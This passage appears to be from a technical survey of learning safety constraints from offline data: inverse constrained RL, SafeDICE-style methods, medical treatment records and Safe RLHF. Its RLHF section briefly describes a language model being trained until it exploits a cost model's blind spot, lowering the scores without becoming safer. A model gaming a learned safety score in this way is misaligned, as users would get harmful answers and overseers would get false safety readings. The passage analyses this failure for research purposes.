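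The learned constraints were also less accurate than one would expect from the violation counts. CF-KKT gave a randomly chosen violating state a higher ĉ than a randomly chosen permitted one 99% of the time on HalfCheetah, but only 62% on BlockedAnt and 60% on BlockedHopper. Guessing would give 50%. On BlockedHopper it also accepted only 24% of the non-expert transitions, although 45% were safe. Removing that much data may have made the policy safer simply by keeping it closer to the expert.

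CF-KKT needs both the simulated variations, which indicate which direction is dangerous, and the demonstrations, which help to place the boundary. When Zhang and colleagues trained ĉ on the variations alone, it ranked states well but rejected every non-expert transition, and the robots earned little or no reward. When they used the KKT conditions alone, ĉ accepted too many transitions on four of the five tasks and mostly ranked states no better than chance.

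The method assumes a known reward with known gradients. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward with a network trained to predict its values, violations rose on every task. On HalfCheetah they reached 133.5 per 1,000 steps, more than with ICSDICE. A network can predict rewards accurately and still get their gradients wrong. Training the network to match the true gradients as well reduced the violations to 51.1, but anyone who has the true gradients has little need to learn the reward. Zhang and colleagues also note that the weights in the loss need adjusting for each environment, and that the variations depend on the dynamics model's predictions away from the demonstrations. If the demonstrations include only high crossings, the model has no data from which to predict what happens on the low bridge.

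### When the form of the constraint is known

If we know that the constraint is a wall, for example, and only its position is unknown, the KKT conditions can be enough to find it. Zhang and colleagues present a separate method for this case, which uses a single demonstration and no simulated variations. It looks for the position that comes closest to making the demonstration optimal under the learned dynamics. At each step, either the expert is at the wall or the wall has no influence. The method handles this condition with mixed-integer programming, a standard optimisation technique for problems that include yes-or-no choices.

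On HalfCheetah, where the position limit is x = −3, the method estimated the limit at −2.98. A version of ICSDICE with the same single unknown estimated it at −1.23. BlockedAnt was tested here with the same position limit instead of the limit on joint speeds. The method was much less accurate there, estimating the limit at −2.05, while ICSDICE estimated it at −3.99.

On BlockedAnt, a learned wall at −2.05 forbids almost a metre of safe ground, whereas one at −3.99 lets the robot go almost a metre too far. Zhang and colleagues link their error to demonstrations that fitted the optimality conditions poorly. Their method also requires every demonstrated position to be on the permitted side of the learned wall, so the robot in the demonstration cannot have gone back much beyond −2.05. Because it stopped short of the true wall, its data give little evidence of where that wall is.

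### Medical records

Hospitals cannot experiment with dangerous doses, but they have extensive records of past treatment. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) used such records to learn a constraint on the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They trained on 14,313 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and kept another 6,275 for validation. Each time step covers four hours, and the state consists of 48 measurements. The actions are the amount of intravenous fluid and the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward depends on a standard score for organ failure.

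Doctors often treat two patients with the same current measurements differently because the patients' histories differ. Fang and colleagues therefore use a transformer, a neural network for sequences, to assign a cost to a whole course of treatment, with more weight on the critical steps.

Fang and colleagues use the records as the expert demonstrations. To generate treatments to compare with them, they train another transformer on the same records to predict the doctor's next action, the patient's next state and the reward, given a target for the total future reward. They then set the target far above what the doctors achieved and generate ten-step treatments. They label all of these treatments as violations and train the cost to be high on them and low on the records.

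This is a weak form of the argument from higher reward, because a treatment generated for a high target would not necessarily achieve it. Fang and colleagues tried targets from 1 to 50. The organ-failure score runs from 0 to 24, so with the reward as printed, the total over ten steps cannot exceed about 7.3. Targets of 10 and above are therefore unreachable, and raising the target made little difference to the resulting policies. They report that most of the generated actions were within the normal range and only some were inappropriate for the patient's state. Many treatments labelled as violations may therefore have been harmless.

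Fang and colleagues then trained policies with the learned cost and compared vasopressor doses, measured in micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors exceeded 0.75, a level associated with higher mortality, in 2.27% of cases. DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from earlier sepsis research, did so in 7.44%. With the learned cost, the best policy never exceeded 0.11. Fang and colleagues do not consider this overly cautious, but they give 0.1 to 0.2 as the typical range, so even the policy's highest doses were near the bottom of that range.

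Equal numbers of patients who had survived and died were ranked by how closely the policy's doses matched the doctor's. The policy's score is the percentage of survivors in the closer half, and guessing would give about 50%. The table gives the scores for both drugs combined, using four offline algorithms and four sources for the cost.

| Algorithm | No cost | Written by hand | Written by GPT-4 | Learned |
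|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOCE | 51.0 | 49.4 | 50.7 | 56.2 |
| COptiDICE | 51.3 | 53.9 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 49.4 | 53.7 | 57.9 | 54.5 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 58.9 | 57.8 | 56.4 | 60.0 |

The best result is 8.85 percentage points above DDPG's. Most of this improvement comes from the decision transformer, which was 7.75 points ahead of DDPG without a cost function. The learned cost function added 1.1 points, less than the standard deviation of either figure.

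The measure may also favour low doses. Doctors give more vasopressors to sicker patients, so a policy that prescribes very little will agree with them mainly about healthier patients, who are more likely to survive anyway. With the handwritten cost, the decision transformer prescribed almost no vasopressors, yet it scored 59.9% on the vasopressor version of the test, compared with DDPG's 51.5%. Severity of illness could also explain why mortality rose with the learned cost, a pattern that Fang and colleagues take as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of treatment.

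They also estimated the policy's expected reward from the records with two standard estimators, which disagreed. Self-normalised importance sampling ranked it best of ten policies, at −3.51, and the doubly robust estimator ranked it worst, at −3.08. For a policy that chose doses at random, the estimates were −3.84 and −0.35, respectively. At least one estimator must be badly wrong, so neither ranking is good evidence. In a second experiment, on mechanical ventilation, importance sampling gave its highest score to a policy that always chose the maximum settings.

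Fang and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the doctors were optimal is unrealistic. An alternative is to write limits that do not depend on this assumption. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) sets minimum values for sepsis patients' oxygen saturation (92%) and urine output (0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour). These limits apply to the patient's condition, so they allow a high dose when a patient needs one. They cover only the dangers their writers thought to include, but a doctor can read them and disagree.

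## When the old data carry labels: unsafe examples, preferences and language models

A doctor who can't write down every limit can still mark a recorded treatment as dangerous. Without such labels, an algorithm has to deduce the constraint from what the expert avoided, which requires a known reward and a nearly optimal expert. Labels let it fit a cost model directly, much as it would train any classifier. The difficulty is that it then uses this model, fitted to one policy's behaviour, to judge another's.

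### Fitting to one policy and judging another

Let ℓ(x; θ) be the cost model's error on an example x, which may be a step, a rollout or a pair of rollouts. We want the error to be small on the target policy π, but the labelled examples come from the behaviour policy b. The importance weights w(x) connect the two:

average over π of ℓ(x; θ) = average over b of w(x) · ℓ(x; θ)

Suppose the bridge logs show how many planks each traveller crossed, but the cost model can distinguish bridges from detours but not one bridge from the other. It must then give both bridges the same cost, although the true cost is 6 for the low bridge and 0 for the other. The best single value for the unconstrained learner's bridge crossings is 4, because two in three of them use the low bridge. The learner with the soft budget takes a bridge 77.5% of the time, so the model predicts an average cost of 3.1, but the true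 average is 0.6. Weighting the old crossings to match this learner's mix of bridges lowers the fitted value to 0.77, which gives the right average.

If the model could distinguish the two bridges, the weights would make no difference with enough data, since the true costs would minimise the error under both policies. Weights help when the model is too simple to be accurate everywhere and needs to be accurate on the routes the new policy takes. They cannot supply labels for routes that nobody took. The model's predictions for those routes are guesses, and a policy trained to combine high reward with low predicted cost will tend to choose routes whose predicted cost is too low.

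### Subtracting the unsafe behaviour

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, avoid fitting a cost model. They start with a small set of recordings labelled as unsafe and a large unlabelled set, and assume that the unlabelled set mixes the behaviour of a safe policy and an unsafe one. If q is the unsafe share, the occupancy measures satisfy

ρ_mix = (1 − q) · ρ_safe + q · ρ_unsafe,

so the safe policy's occupancy measure is

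ρ_safe = (ρ_mix − q · ρ_unsafe) / (1 − q).

In the bridge example, the mixture used for ICSDICE comes half from the expert and half from the unconstrained learner, and contains 30% low crossings, 52.5% high crossings and 17.5% detours. The labelled set contains only the unconstrained learner's crossings. Subtracting half of that learner's frequencies from the mixture and doubling the result gives 0% low crossings, 75% high crossings and 25% detours, which are the expert's frequencies. The high crossings in the labelled set do no harm, although a simple classifier might have learned to avoid them.

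The share q is unknown, so Jang and colleagues use the largest value that leaves no negative frequencies, which is the minimum of ρ_mix / ρ_unsafe over all state-action pairs. In the example, this ratio is 0.5 for the low bridge and 1.75 for the other routes, so the minimum, 0.5, is the correct share. The rule is exact if the unsafe policy does at least one thing that the safe policy never does.

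Otherwise the rule subtracts too much. Suppose the unsafe traveller always takes the low bridge and the safe one is the learner with the soft budget, who takes it one time in ten. Given an even mixture of the two, the rule estimates q as 0.55 and recovers a policy that never uses the low bridge, which turns a soft constraint into a hard one. The error in this example also exceeds the paper's bound. The paper bounds the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) by ε/(1 + ε) if the safe policy's frequency is at most ε times the unsafe policy's somewhere. Here that bound is 0.091, but the actual distance is 0.1. The proof has a sign error, and the correct bound is ε.

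Noise in the estimates has the opposite effect. The algorithm estimates the ratio with a classifier and takes the minimum over the data, and the minimum of many noisy estimates is usually too low. If q were estimated as 0.4 in the first example, the recovered policy would still take the low bridge on 10% of crossings.

Once SafeDICE has q, it finds occupancy ratios by solving a single convex minimisation problem, much as OptiDICE does. It then uses the ratios to weight the recorded actions for behaviour cloning. The method works without a reward function, but it doesn't produce a cost function that could be used elsewhere.

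Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on five simulated tasks, using data from one policy trained to avoid costs and another trained to ignore them. It was safer than four alternatives on every measure except the cost of the worst tenth of pole-balancing runs, where some starting positions make a violation unavoidable. On a walking task, its advantage grew as they reduced the number of labelled recordings from 50 to 5. But these datasets were mixtures of two policies, as the method assumes.

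### When the recordings vary in safety

Real drivers range from safe to unsafe, so *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) allows the unlabelled recordings to have any level of cost. It assumes only that these recordings earn a high reward and have a lower average cost than the labelled ones.

OSIL learns a cost between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair. Writing C(τ) for the discounted total over a rollout, it models the probability that an unsafe rollout costs more than an unlabelled one as

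exp(C(τ_unsafe)) / [exp(C(τ_unsafe)) + exp(C(τ_unlabelled))],

and trains the costs to make this probability high for every such pair. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. Some of the labels are wrong, because an unlabelled rollout may be just as dangerous. On the bridge, this does little damage. If both crossings in a pair are low, their totals are equal and the probability is one half whatever the costs are, so the pair has no influence. Pairs with a high crossing or a detour on the unlabelled side still raise the cost of the planks. All six planks rise together, though, as they did under the likelihood gradient.

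The algorithm then trains a cost critic on the unlabelled transitions and learns a policy that imitates the recorded actions while keeping the critic's estimate low. Burnwal and colleagues begin with a cost budget, but their final objective replaces it with a penalty whose weight rises when the critic estimates a higher cost for the policy's actions than for the recorded ones.

Burnwal and colleagues used six tasks from the DSRL benchmark and compared the results with those of a policy trained on the true rewards and costs. OSIL was nearly as safe as that policy and kept a high reward. SafeDICE did about as well as plain cloning of the unlabelled data on most tasks, perhaps because its two-type assumption was false here. Burnwal and colleagues report that, averaged over the tasks, OSIL outperformed the best alternative by a factor of nearly 2.8. That factor depends on the scale, which sets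 the cost of the fully informed policy to zero. All the methods got worse with fewer unsafe examples. Burnwal and colleagues regard the need for many high-reward recordings as the main limitation.

### One careful expert and one fast one

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of good examples rather than examples of what to avoid. One set contains safe demonstrations that may be slow, and the other contains fast ones that may be unsafe. The method looks for the occupancy measure closest in KL divergence to the fast expert's, among those that include only state-action pairs the safe expert also visits.

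In the bridge example, suppose the fast expert is the unconstrained learner and the safe expert takes the detour on 75% of crossings and the high bridge on 25%. DexDICE considers only whether the safe expert ever does something, not how often, so its condition rules out just the low bridge. Rescaling the fast expert's other frequencies then gives 75% high crossings and 25% detours, which are the original expert's proportions, although no such expert contributed data. A method that instead minimised the sum of the divergences from the two experts would split its crossings evenly between the high bridge and the detour, because it would also take into account how often the safe expert chooses each.

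With continuous states, almost no new state matches a recorded one, so the algorithm has to estimate which pairs are safe. It trains a classifier to separate the safe demonstrations from a larger unlabelled set, and chooses a threshold that rejects about 1% of the steps in the safe demonstrations.

Seo and colleagues tested it on the 38 tasks in DSRL with ten demonstrations of each kind. In the table, the cost limit is again 1.

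| Tasks | DexDICE: reward, cost | Matching both experts: reward, cost | Cloning the fast expert: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21) | 0.37, 0.71 | 0.27, 0.68 | 0.46, 1.99 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 0.59, 0.63 | 0.46, 1.02 | 0.57, 1.47 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.50, 0.69 | 0.33, 0.28 | 0.76, 1.68 |

DexDICE stayed within the limit on 31 tasks and earned the most reward of any safe method on 19. The method that matched both experts stayed within the limit on 32 tasks but earned the most reward of any safe method on only nine.

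They also drove a wheeled robot by joystick around two obstacles, ten times aggressively and ten times conservatively, and used 94 further runs as unlabelled data. The trained robot reached the goal in all ten trials without coming unsafely close to an obstacle, and took 16.9 seconds on average. A policy cloned from the conservative runs took 36.0 seconds, reached the goal eight times, and spent 3.8% of its time too close to an obstacle.

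The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an ideal policy confined to the estimated safe set has a high probability of never visiting an unsafe pair. The trained policy gives every action some probability, so it can leave that set, which is consistent with its violations on seven of the 38 tasks. The theorem also counts everything outside the safe demonstrations as unsafe, which is a problem when there are few demonstrations, and the method struggled when it had only two.

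Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, combine expert demonstrations with undesirable ones. Their method, ContraDICE, minimises

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_good) − α · KL(ρ ‖ ρ_bad),

which rewards a policy for resembling the good data and for differing from the bad. Maximising a divergence usually makes optimisation unstable. Here, expanding both terms leaves (1 − α) · Σ ρ log ρ plus a part that is linear in ρ, so the problem is convex as long as α is at most 1.

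The second term can make the learner stricter than the expert. Suppose the good data come from the learner with the soft budget, which takes the low bridge on 10% of crossings. If the bad data come from the unconstrained learner and α is 0.5, the best policy takes the low bridge on only 0.8% of crossings.

Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 combinations of simulated robot task and dataset, using one expert recording, a few bad ones (ten on the locomotion tasks) and a large unlabelled set. On a scale where the expert scores 100, ContraDICE averaged 94.1, compared with 78.8 for a version without the bad data and 19.5 for SafeDICE. The first comparison is more informative because SafeDICE had no way to use the expert recording. These results are weak evidence about safety, because the score measures reward and the bad recordings on the locomotion tasks came from random or moderately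 skilled policies. Learning to avoid failures such as falling over does not show that a robot can learn to avoid running fast through a forbidden area.

### Rankings in place of a normalising constant

Labels can also remove the need for fresh samples in constraint inference itself. The maximum-entropy likelihood requires them because its normalising constant Z covers every feasible rollout. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, replace it with the probability that a person prefers one recorded rollout to another:

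P(i preferred to j) = exp(β · r̄ᵢ) / [exp(β · r̄ᵢ) + exp(β · r̄ⱼ)]

Here r̄ is a rollout's average reward per step, including a penalty for breaking the unknown constraints. The denominator now contains only two rollouts, and both are in the data. An algorithm can test a new guess at the constraints by recalculating these probabilities, without training a policy.

As in other constraint inference, the ordinary reward is known. The algorithm repeatedly proposes a random change to the size of a penalty or to whether a feature is a constraint. It keeps any change that makes the rankings more probable and sometimes keeps one that doesn't. This procedure, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, samples from the range of plausible constraints.

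A ranking gives limited information about the size of a penalty. On the bridge, using total rewards for simplicity and β = 1, the probability of preferring the high bridge to the low one is 3 / (3 + 6 · exp(−p)), where p is the penalty on the low bridge. This probability is one third with no penalty, one half when p is 0.69, and 0.99 when p is 5. If people always prefer the high bridge, a larger penalty always fits better. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore ask the person to sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and to state roughly how the gaps between them compare. They then subtract a margin from the preferred rollout's score in the formula and adjust the margin until the learned rewards reproduce those gaps.

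In a navigation task with penalties of 10 and 100, the method identified both constraints from 60 demonstrations per group, and the margins brought the estimated penalties closer to the true values. On two robots with a single position limit, its estimates were more accurate than those from the method of Gaurav and colleagues, which trains a policy in every round. The squared error of the estimated limit was 0.07 for HalfCheetah, compared with 69.7 for the older method, and 0.20 for Ant, compared with 103.4. Each run took just under an hour instead of about six. However, the two methods received different information. The new one had 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, sorted into groups, whereas the older one had 200 described as good, some of which broke the constraint.

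### Language models: fresh answers, old judgements

Language models are the largest application of learned preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model, a reward model is trained to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. Nothing follows the answer, so this is a one-decision problem like the bridge example.

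*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, adds a safety constraint. People judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and their judgments are used to train a reward model and a cost model, respectively. The algorithm solves the usual constrained problem with a Lagrange multiplier λ. It assigns the reward and the cost at the last token of each answer, and adjusts λ using a moving average of the cost model's outputs.

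Comparisons between answers are not enough to enforce a safety limit, because they depend only on the difference between two costs. Adding 10 to every cost would leave the predicted comparisons unchanged but could put every answer over the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) therefore describes a cost model that also learns from labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe, where an answer counts as safe if its cost is zero or below.

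*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies the limit to the average over the current model's own answers. The model can easily generate new answers, and harmful ones do no damage if nobody reads them, but new human judgements are expensive. This reverses the usual situation in robotics, because the samples are on-policy while the cost model that scores them was trained on another policy's answers.

Suppose the cost model wrongly scores one style of harmful answer as safe, and that style makes up 1% of the old model's answers. The mistake barely affects the cost model's training loss. If the style also earns a high reward, reinforcement learning may raise its share to 50%, and the error in the average cost becomes 50 times as large. The multiplier λ does not correct for this error, because it depends on the same cost model.

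For the same reason, the cost model's scores are a poor way to judge whether training worked. *BeaverTails* (2023) applied this kind of training to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and afterwards reported higher rewards and lower costs, with the costs scored by a static cost model. A language model trained to lower a cost model's scores will usually lower them, whether or not its answers become safer.

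Later methods mostly change the constraint or how to enforce it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several. HC-RLHF (2025) requires the limit to hold with high confidence, RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO (2025) uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. A stricter limit on a cost model's output is reliable only if the cost model is accurate, so these methods still need accurate judgements of the new answers.

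### Reweighting old comparisons

One option is to collect new comparisons whenever the language model changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reweight the old ones instead. Let π₁ be the model that wrote the compared answers, πᵢ the current model, y⁺ the preferred answer to a prompt x, and y⁻ the other. The weight is

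w = [πᵢ(y⁺ | x) · πᵢ(y⁻ | x)] / [π₁(y⁺ | x) · π₁(y⁻ | x)],

and the new reward model R minimises the average over the old comparisons of

−w · log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the weighted loss from the start of the section. The probability that a person prefers y⁺ is the same whichever model wrote the answers, so it cancels from the weight, just as transition probabilities do. An older method, weighted preference optimisation, uses only the numerator, which is correct only if the old model was equally likely to write every answer.

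Coverage holds in principle, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability. In practice the weights can be enormous. If the current model makes each word-piece just 10% more likely, two answers of 50 word-pieces have a joint weight of about 14,000. The paper's bound on the reward model's excess error is proportional to the largest weight W:

4W · (complexity of the reward model) + W · C · √((2/N) · ln(2/δ))

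Here N is the number of comparisons, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which alone turns a weight of 14,000 into 1.01. They also limit the weights by comparing the current model with a mixture of the two models. In the earlier example, where one cost had to cover both bridges, the correct weights lower the fitted cost from 4 to 0.77, but flattened weights leave it at 4.00.

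They train the language model until it converges, refit the reward model with the new weights, and repeat. They also change the penalty that keeps the language model close to a reference model. Their reference is the model from the previous round, rather than the original model that ordinary RLHF uses throughout. The table gives the percentage of answers that a larger reward model, used in place of human judges, rated above a reference answer.

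| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

These gains required no new judgements, but most of them probably don't come from the reweighting. In an ablation on the summary task, with one random seed, ordinary RLHF scored 59.6%. Changing only the reference model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method with two rounds scored 68.6%. Reweighting was unlikely to add much more, because the weights were so close to 1. Better evidence for it comes from a small two-dimensional problem in which Ackermann and colleagues did not flatten the weights. The reweighted method came close to the best policy in three rounds, while ordinary training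 stalled.

The experiments cover rewards for summaries and chat, not safety costs. The same formula would apply to a cost model, but flattening the weights would be riskier there, because large weights matter most for harmful answers that have become common since the comparisons were collected. The method also needs the probability of each answer under the model that wrote it. This is easy to record when the answer is written but may be impossible to recover for comparisons gathered from several models.

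## What data from other policies cannot reveal

An estimate from another policy's data can be wrong because there are too few samples or because the data lack the necessary information. More data or a better estimator will reduce only the first kind of error.

### A zero in the log

Suppose an operator's log of 300 crossings records no use of the low bridge. If the operator used that bridge at least 1% of the time, the chance of such a log would be at most 5%, so the true rate is probably below 1%. This part of the uncertainty is statistical, so more data reduces it. If the log covered 3,000 crossings and still recorded no use of the low bridge, the limit would fall to 0.1%.

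We can't tell from the log why the rate is so low. The log would contain no low crossings if a rule forbade the low bridge, or if nobody had ever thought of trying it. Because both explanations predict the same data, no amount of it changes the odds between them.

Weighting the recorded crossings can't fill the gap, because none of them used the low bridge. The doubly robust estimator fills it with a model's prediction. If the model predicts five planks for the low bridge, the estimated average for the unconstrained learner is 3 planks per crossing. If it predicts none, the estimate is 0. The true average is 3.6, but the data contains no low crossings that could be used to correct either prediction.

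In constraint inference, the evidence for the constraint is that the demonstrators never cross the low bridge. If the comparison data contain no low crossings either, the gradient for each plank is 0 − 0 = 0, and ζ keeps its initial value. An algorithm that starts with everything allowed will still allow the low bridge, while one that forbids whatever nobody demonstrated will forbid it, and both answers fit the data. ICSDICE needs recorded violations for the same reason.

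### Why an expert might avoid something

Even when the comparison data include low crossings, a constraint is only one of four possible reasons for the expert to avoid them. ICRL infers a constraint by ruling out the other three, and it needs an assumption to rule out each one.

| Reason for avoiding the low bridge | Assumption that rules it out | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|
| It is forbidden | – | – |
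| It is unrewarding | We know the expert's reward | The bridge is slower than we think |
| It is unreachable | The expert and the learner face the same starting points and dynamics | The simulator lacks a locked gate |
| The expert doesn't know about it | The expert is optimal, or nearly so | The bridge is missing from the expert's map |

Demonstrations quickly rule out chance as an explanation. If the low bridge were allowed, reachable, known to the expert and had its assumed weight of 6, the probability that ten crossings would all avoid it would be 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. If its true weight were 1, the probability would be 11%. But if the bridge were unreachable or unknown to the expert, the probability would be 1, the same as if it were forbidden. More demonstrations are evidence only against explanations under which the expert would occasionally use the low bridge.

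Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use reward advantage to determine which of the actions an expert avoids must carry a cost. An action's reward advantage is the extra total reward the expert would earn by taking it once and then carrying on as usual. An avoided action must cost more than the expert's own behaviour if its advantage is positive, and must not cost more otherwise.

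The second half of this condition is a convention, because an optimal expert would avoid an unrewarding route whether or not it was dangerous. The detour therefore gets no cost, even if a second lion is on it.

### What a constrained expert's behaviour determines

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse problem, in which the constraint is known and the reward is not. In their simplest example, an expert chooses repeatedly between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, with an entropy bonus. Without a constraint, the expert takes the better action 88% of the time, from which we can infer that the rewards differ by exactly 2. If a constraint limits that action to 75% of choices, the expert takes it 75% of the time for any difference of 1.10 or more, so we can't infer the exact difference or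 how often the expert would take the action without the constraint.

Their general theorem says that an expert's occupancy measure μ is optimal for exactly those rewards that have the form

∇f(μ) + shaping + (non-negative multiples of the binding constraints' costs) − (any non-negative amounts on state-action pairs the expert never visits).

Here f is the regulariser, such as the negative of the entropy bonus. A binding constraint is one whose budget the expert uses up. Shaping means adding η(s) − γ · (expected η(s′)) to the reward at each step, for any function η of the state. The later terms cancel the earlier ones, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

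The last term in the formula covers actions the expert never takes. An entropy bonus gives every action some probability, so there are no such actions. With a squared penalty instead, the unconstrained expert in the example always takes the better action, as it would for any reward difference of at least 1.

The same result limits what ICRL can recover. With an entropy bonus and a soft constraint, the expert's behaviour determines r − λc up to shaping, so if we know r, we know λc only up to shaping. Suppose the expert is the traveller with the soft budget, who takes the low bridge on 10% of crossings. The total penalty on the low route must then be 2.60, but it could be 0.43 on each plank or 2.60 on the third plank alone, because moving the penalty along a route is a form of shaping. We therefore couldn't locate the lion from these demonstrations, however many we had.

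Statistical error does shrink with more demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for bounded rewards built from d features, the learned policy comes within ε of the expert's performance with probability 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations is at least

(32R²/ε²) · log(2d/δ),

where R is the largest feature value, and the demonstrations are long enough. With R = 1, 36 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 23,000. But matching the expert's policy does not require the right reward. They also prove that a learned reward gives the right policy for all nearby dynamics and every budget only if it equals the true reward up to a constant.

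They tested this on a grid of 36 cells with two constrained regions, using the expert's exact occupancy measure to avoid sampling error. After learning the reward, they removed the constraints and compared the resulting policy's occupancy measure with the expert's. The sum of the absolute differences, which can be at most 2, was 0.0000001 when only the 20 boundary cells could have a reward and 0.021 when any cell could, because the restriction supplied information that the expert's behaviour lacked. When the method ignored the constraints during learning, the sums were 0.24 and 0.28, respectively.

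### Demonstrations of several tasks

Experts with different goals can also supply some of the missing information. Kim and colleagues explain why data from a single task tends to produce a constraint that forbids too much. A learner with an entropy bonus visits every state it can reach, so the constraint that best separates it from the expert forbids every state the expert did not visit. If such a constraint wrongly banned the detour, a careful traveller who took the detour once to deliver a parcel there would reveal the mistake.

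The multi-task version of their game assumes all tasks share the same dynamics and constraint. From the cost functions under which every expert is safe, it chooses the one that penalises the learners most on average over the tasks. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls the robot could walk through at a cost. Each of the ten tasks had its own goal and one of two starting positions. They published maps of the learned walls on a grid of 100 cells, of which 64 are open. The table counts the open cells that each map marks as wall.

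| Constraint learned from | Open cells marked as wall |
|---|---|
| One task | 15 |
| Ten tasks separately, then averaged | 16 |
| Ten tasks separately, taking the strictest value | 33 |
| Ten tasks together | 0 |

All four maps include every real wall. The single-task map also blocks seven of the ten cells in the column that contains the goals. Taking the strictest value was bound to make the errors worse, because a visit from one safe expert is enough to show that a cell is safe. The most lenient value would have been a fairer comparison, but the paper does not report it.

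Kim and colleagues state that the constraint can be recovered exactly, up to scale, from as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, provided the constraint holds back each expert. For the grid of 36 cells with four actions, that would be 144 experts. Even this many is not enough because of shaping, which their proof overlooks. If every traveller who steps onto the low bridge must cross all six planks, moving the cost from one plank to another does not change any policy's total cost in any task.

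The second guarantee has weaker requirements. If tasks are drawn at random from some distribution and there are enough of them, the learned constraint leads to policies that are nearly as safe and rewarding as the experts', on average over new tasks from the same distribution. The number of tasks required grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate constraints, but quadratically with the rollout length. The guarantee does not cover tasks from a different distribution.

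The method of Lindner and colleagues needs no reward and allows only mixtures of the experts' behaviour. It is safe whatever the reason for a gap in the data, because a mixture of policies that each stay within the budget also stays within it. Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited to repeating what the experts did could do very badly on a new task.

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) also does not assume a known reward. Its method learns one overall reward from the demonstrations, then splits it into a task reward and a remainder. It builds the task reward from features the user chooses, fitting it to explain as much of the expert's behaviour as possible, and treats the remainder as the constraint. In simulated tasks such as carrying an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15°, the success rate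 in new scenarios was up to 72% higher than the next best method's. The method relies on the user's features in place of a known reward, so if a feature is missing, it could treat an ordinary preference as a constraint.

### Knowing when there are too few demonstrations

If we can't get more demonstrations, it helps to know how far to trust the constraint. Liu and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the constraint model has to predict costs for state-action pairs unlike those it was trained on, and Liu and colleagues consider it a critical unsolved problem. Xu and Liu (2024) argue in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a method must model uncertainty during training for its constraints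 to be robust.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes each rollout by a Beta distribution over the fraction of people who would judge it safe. Its two parameters act as counts of the evidence for and against safety, with one added to each. To be cautious, the method replaces the distribution's average with the value that, at 90% confidence, the true fraction exceeds with probability 0.9. With n pieces of evidence for safety and none against, this value is 0.1^(1/(n + 1)), which is 0.10 with no evidence, 0.56 with three pieces and 0.93 with thirty. In practice, a neural network estimates the counts.

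More demonstrations allow a looser constraint at the same confidence level, so the user can test whether there are enough. The user sets a confidence level and a target reward, then collects more demonstrations if the policy trained under the learned constraint earns less than the target. On a simulated walking robot at 80% confidence, the violation rate eventually fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and reward was higher with more demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

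This test can't distinguish a shortage of demonstrations from a constraint that lowers the achievable reward. If the user demands a reward of 1.5 on the bridge, where the best permitted route earns 1.10, the test will always indicate that more demonstrations are needed. It also can't distinguish a shortage of demonstrations from demonstrations that lack the relevant information. An optimal expert who always takes the high bridge will never provide evidence about the detour, however many crossings we record.

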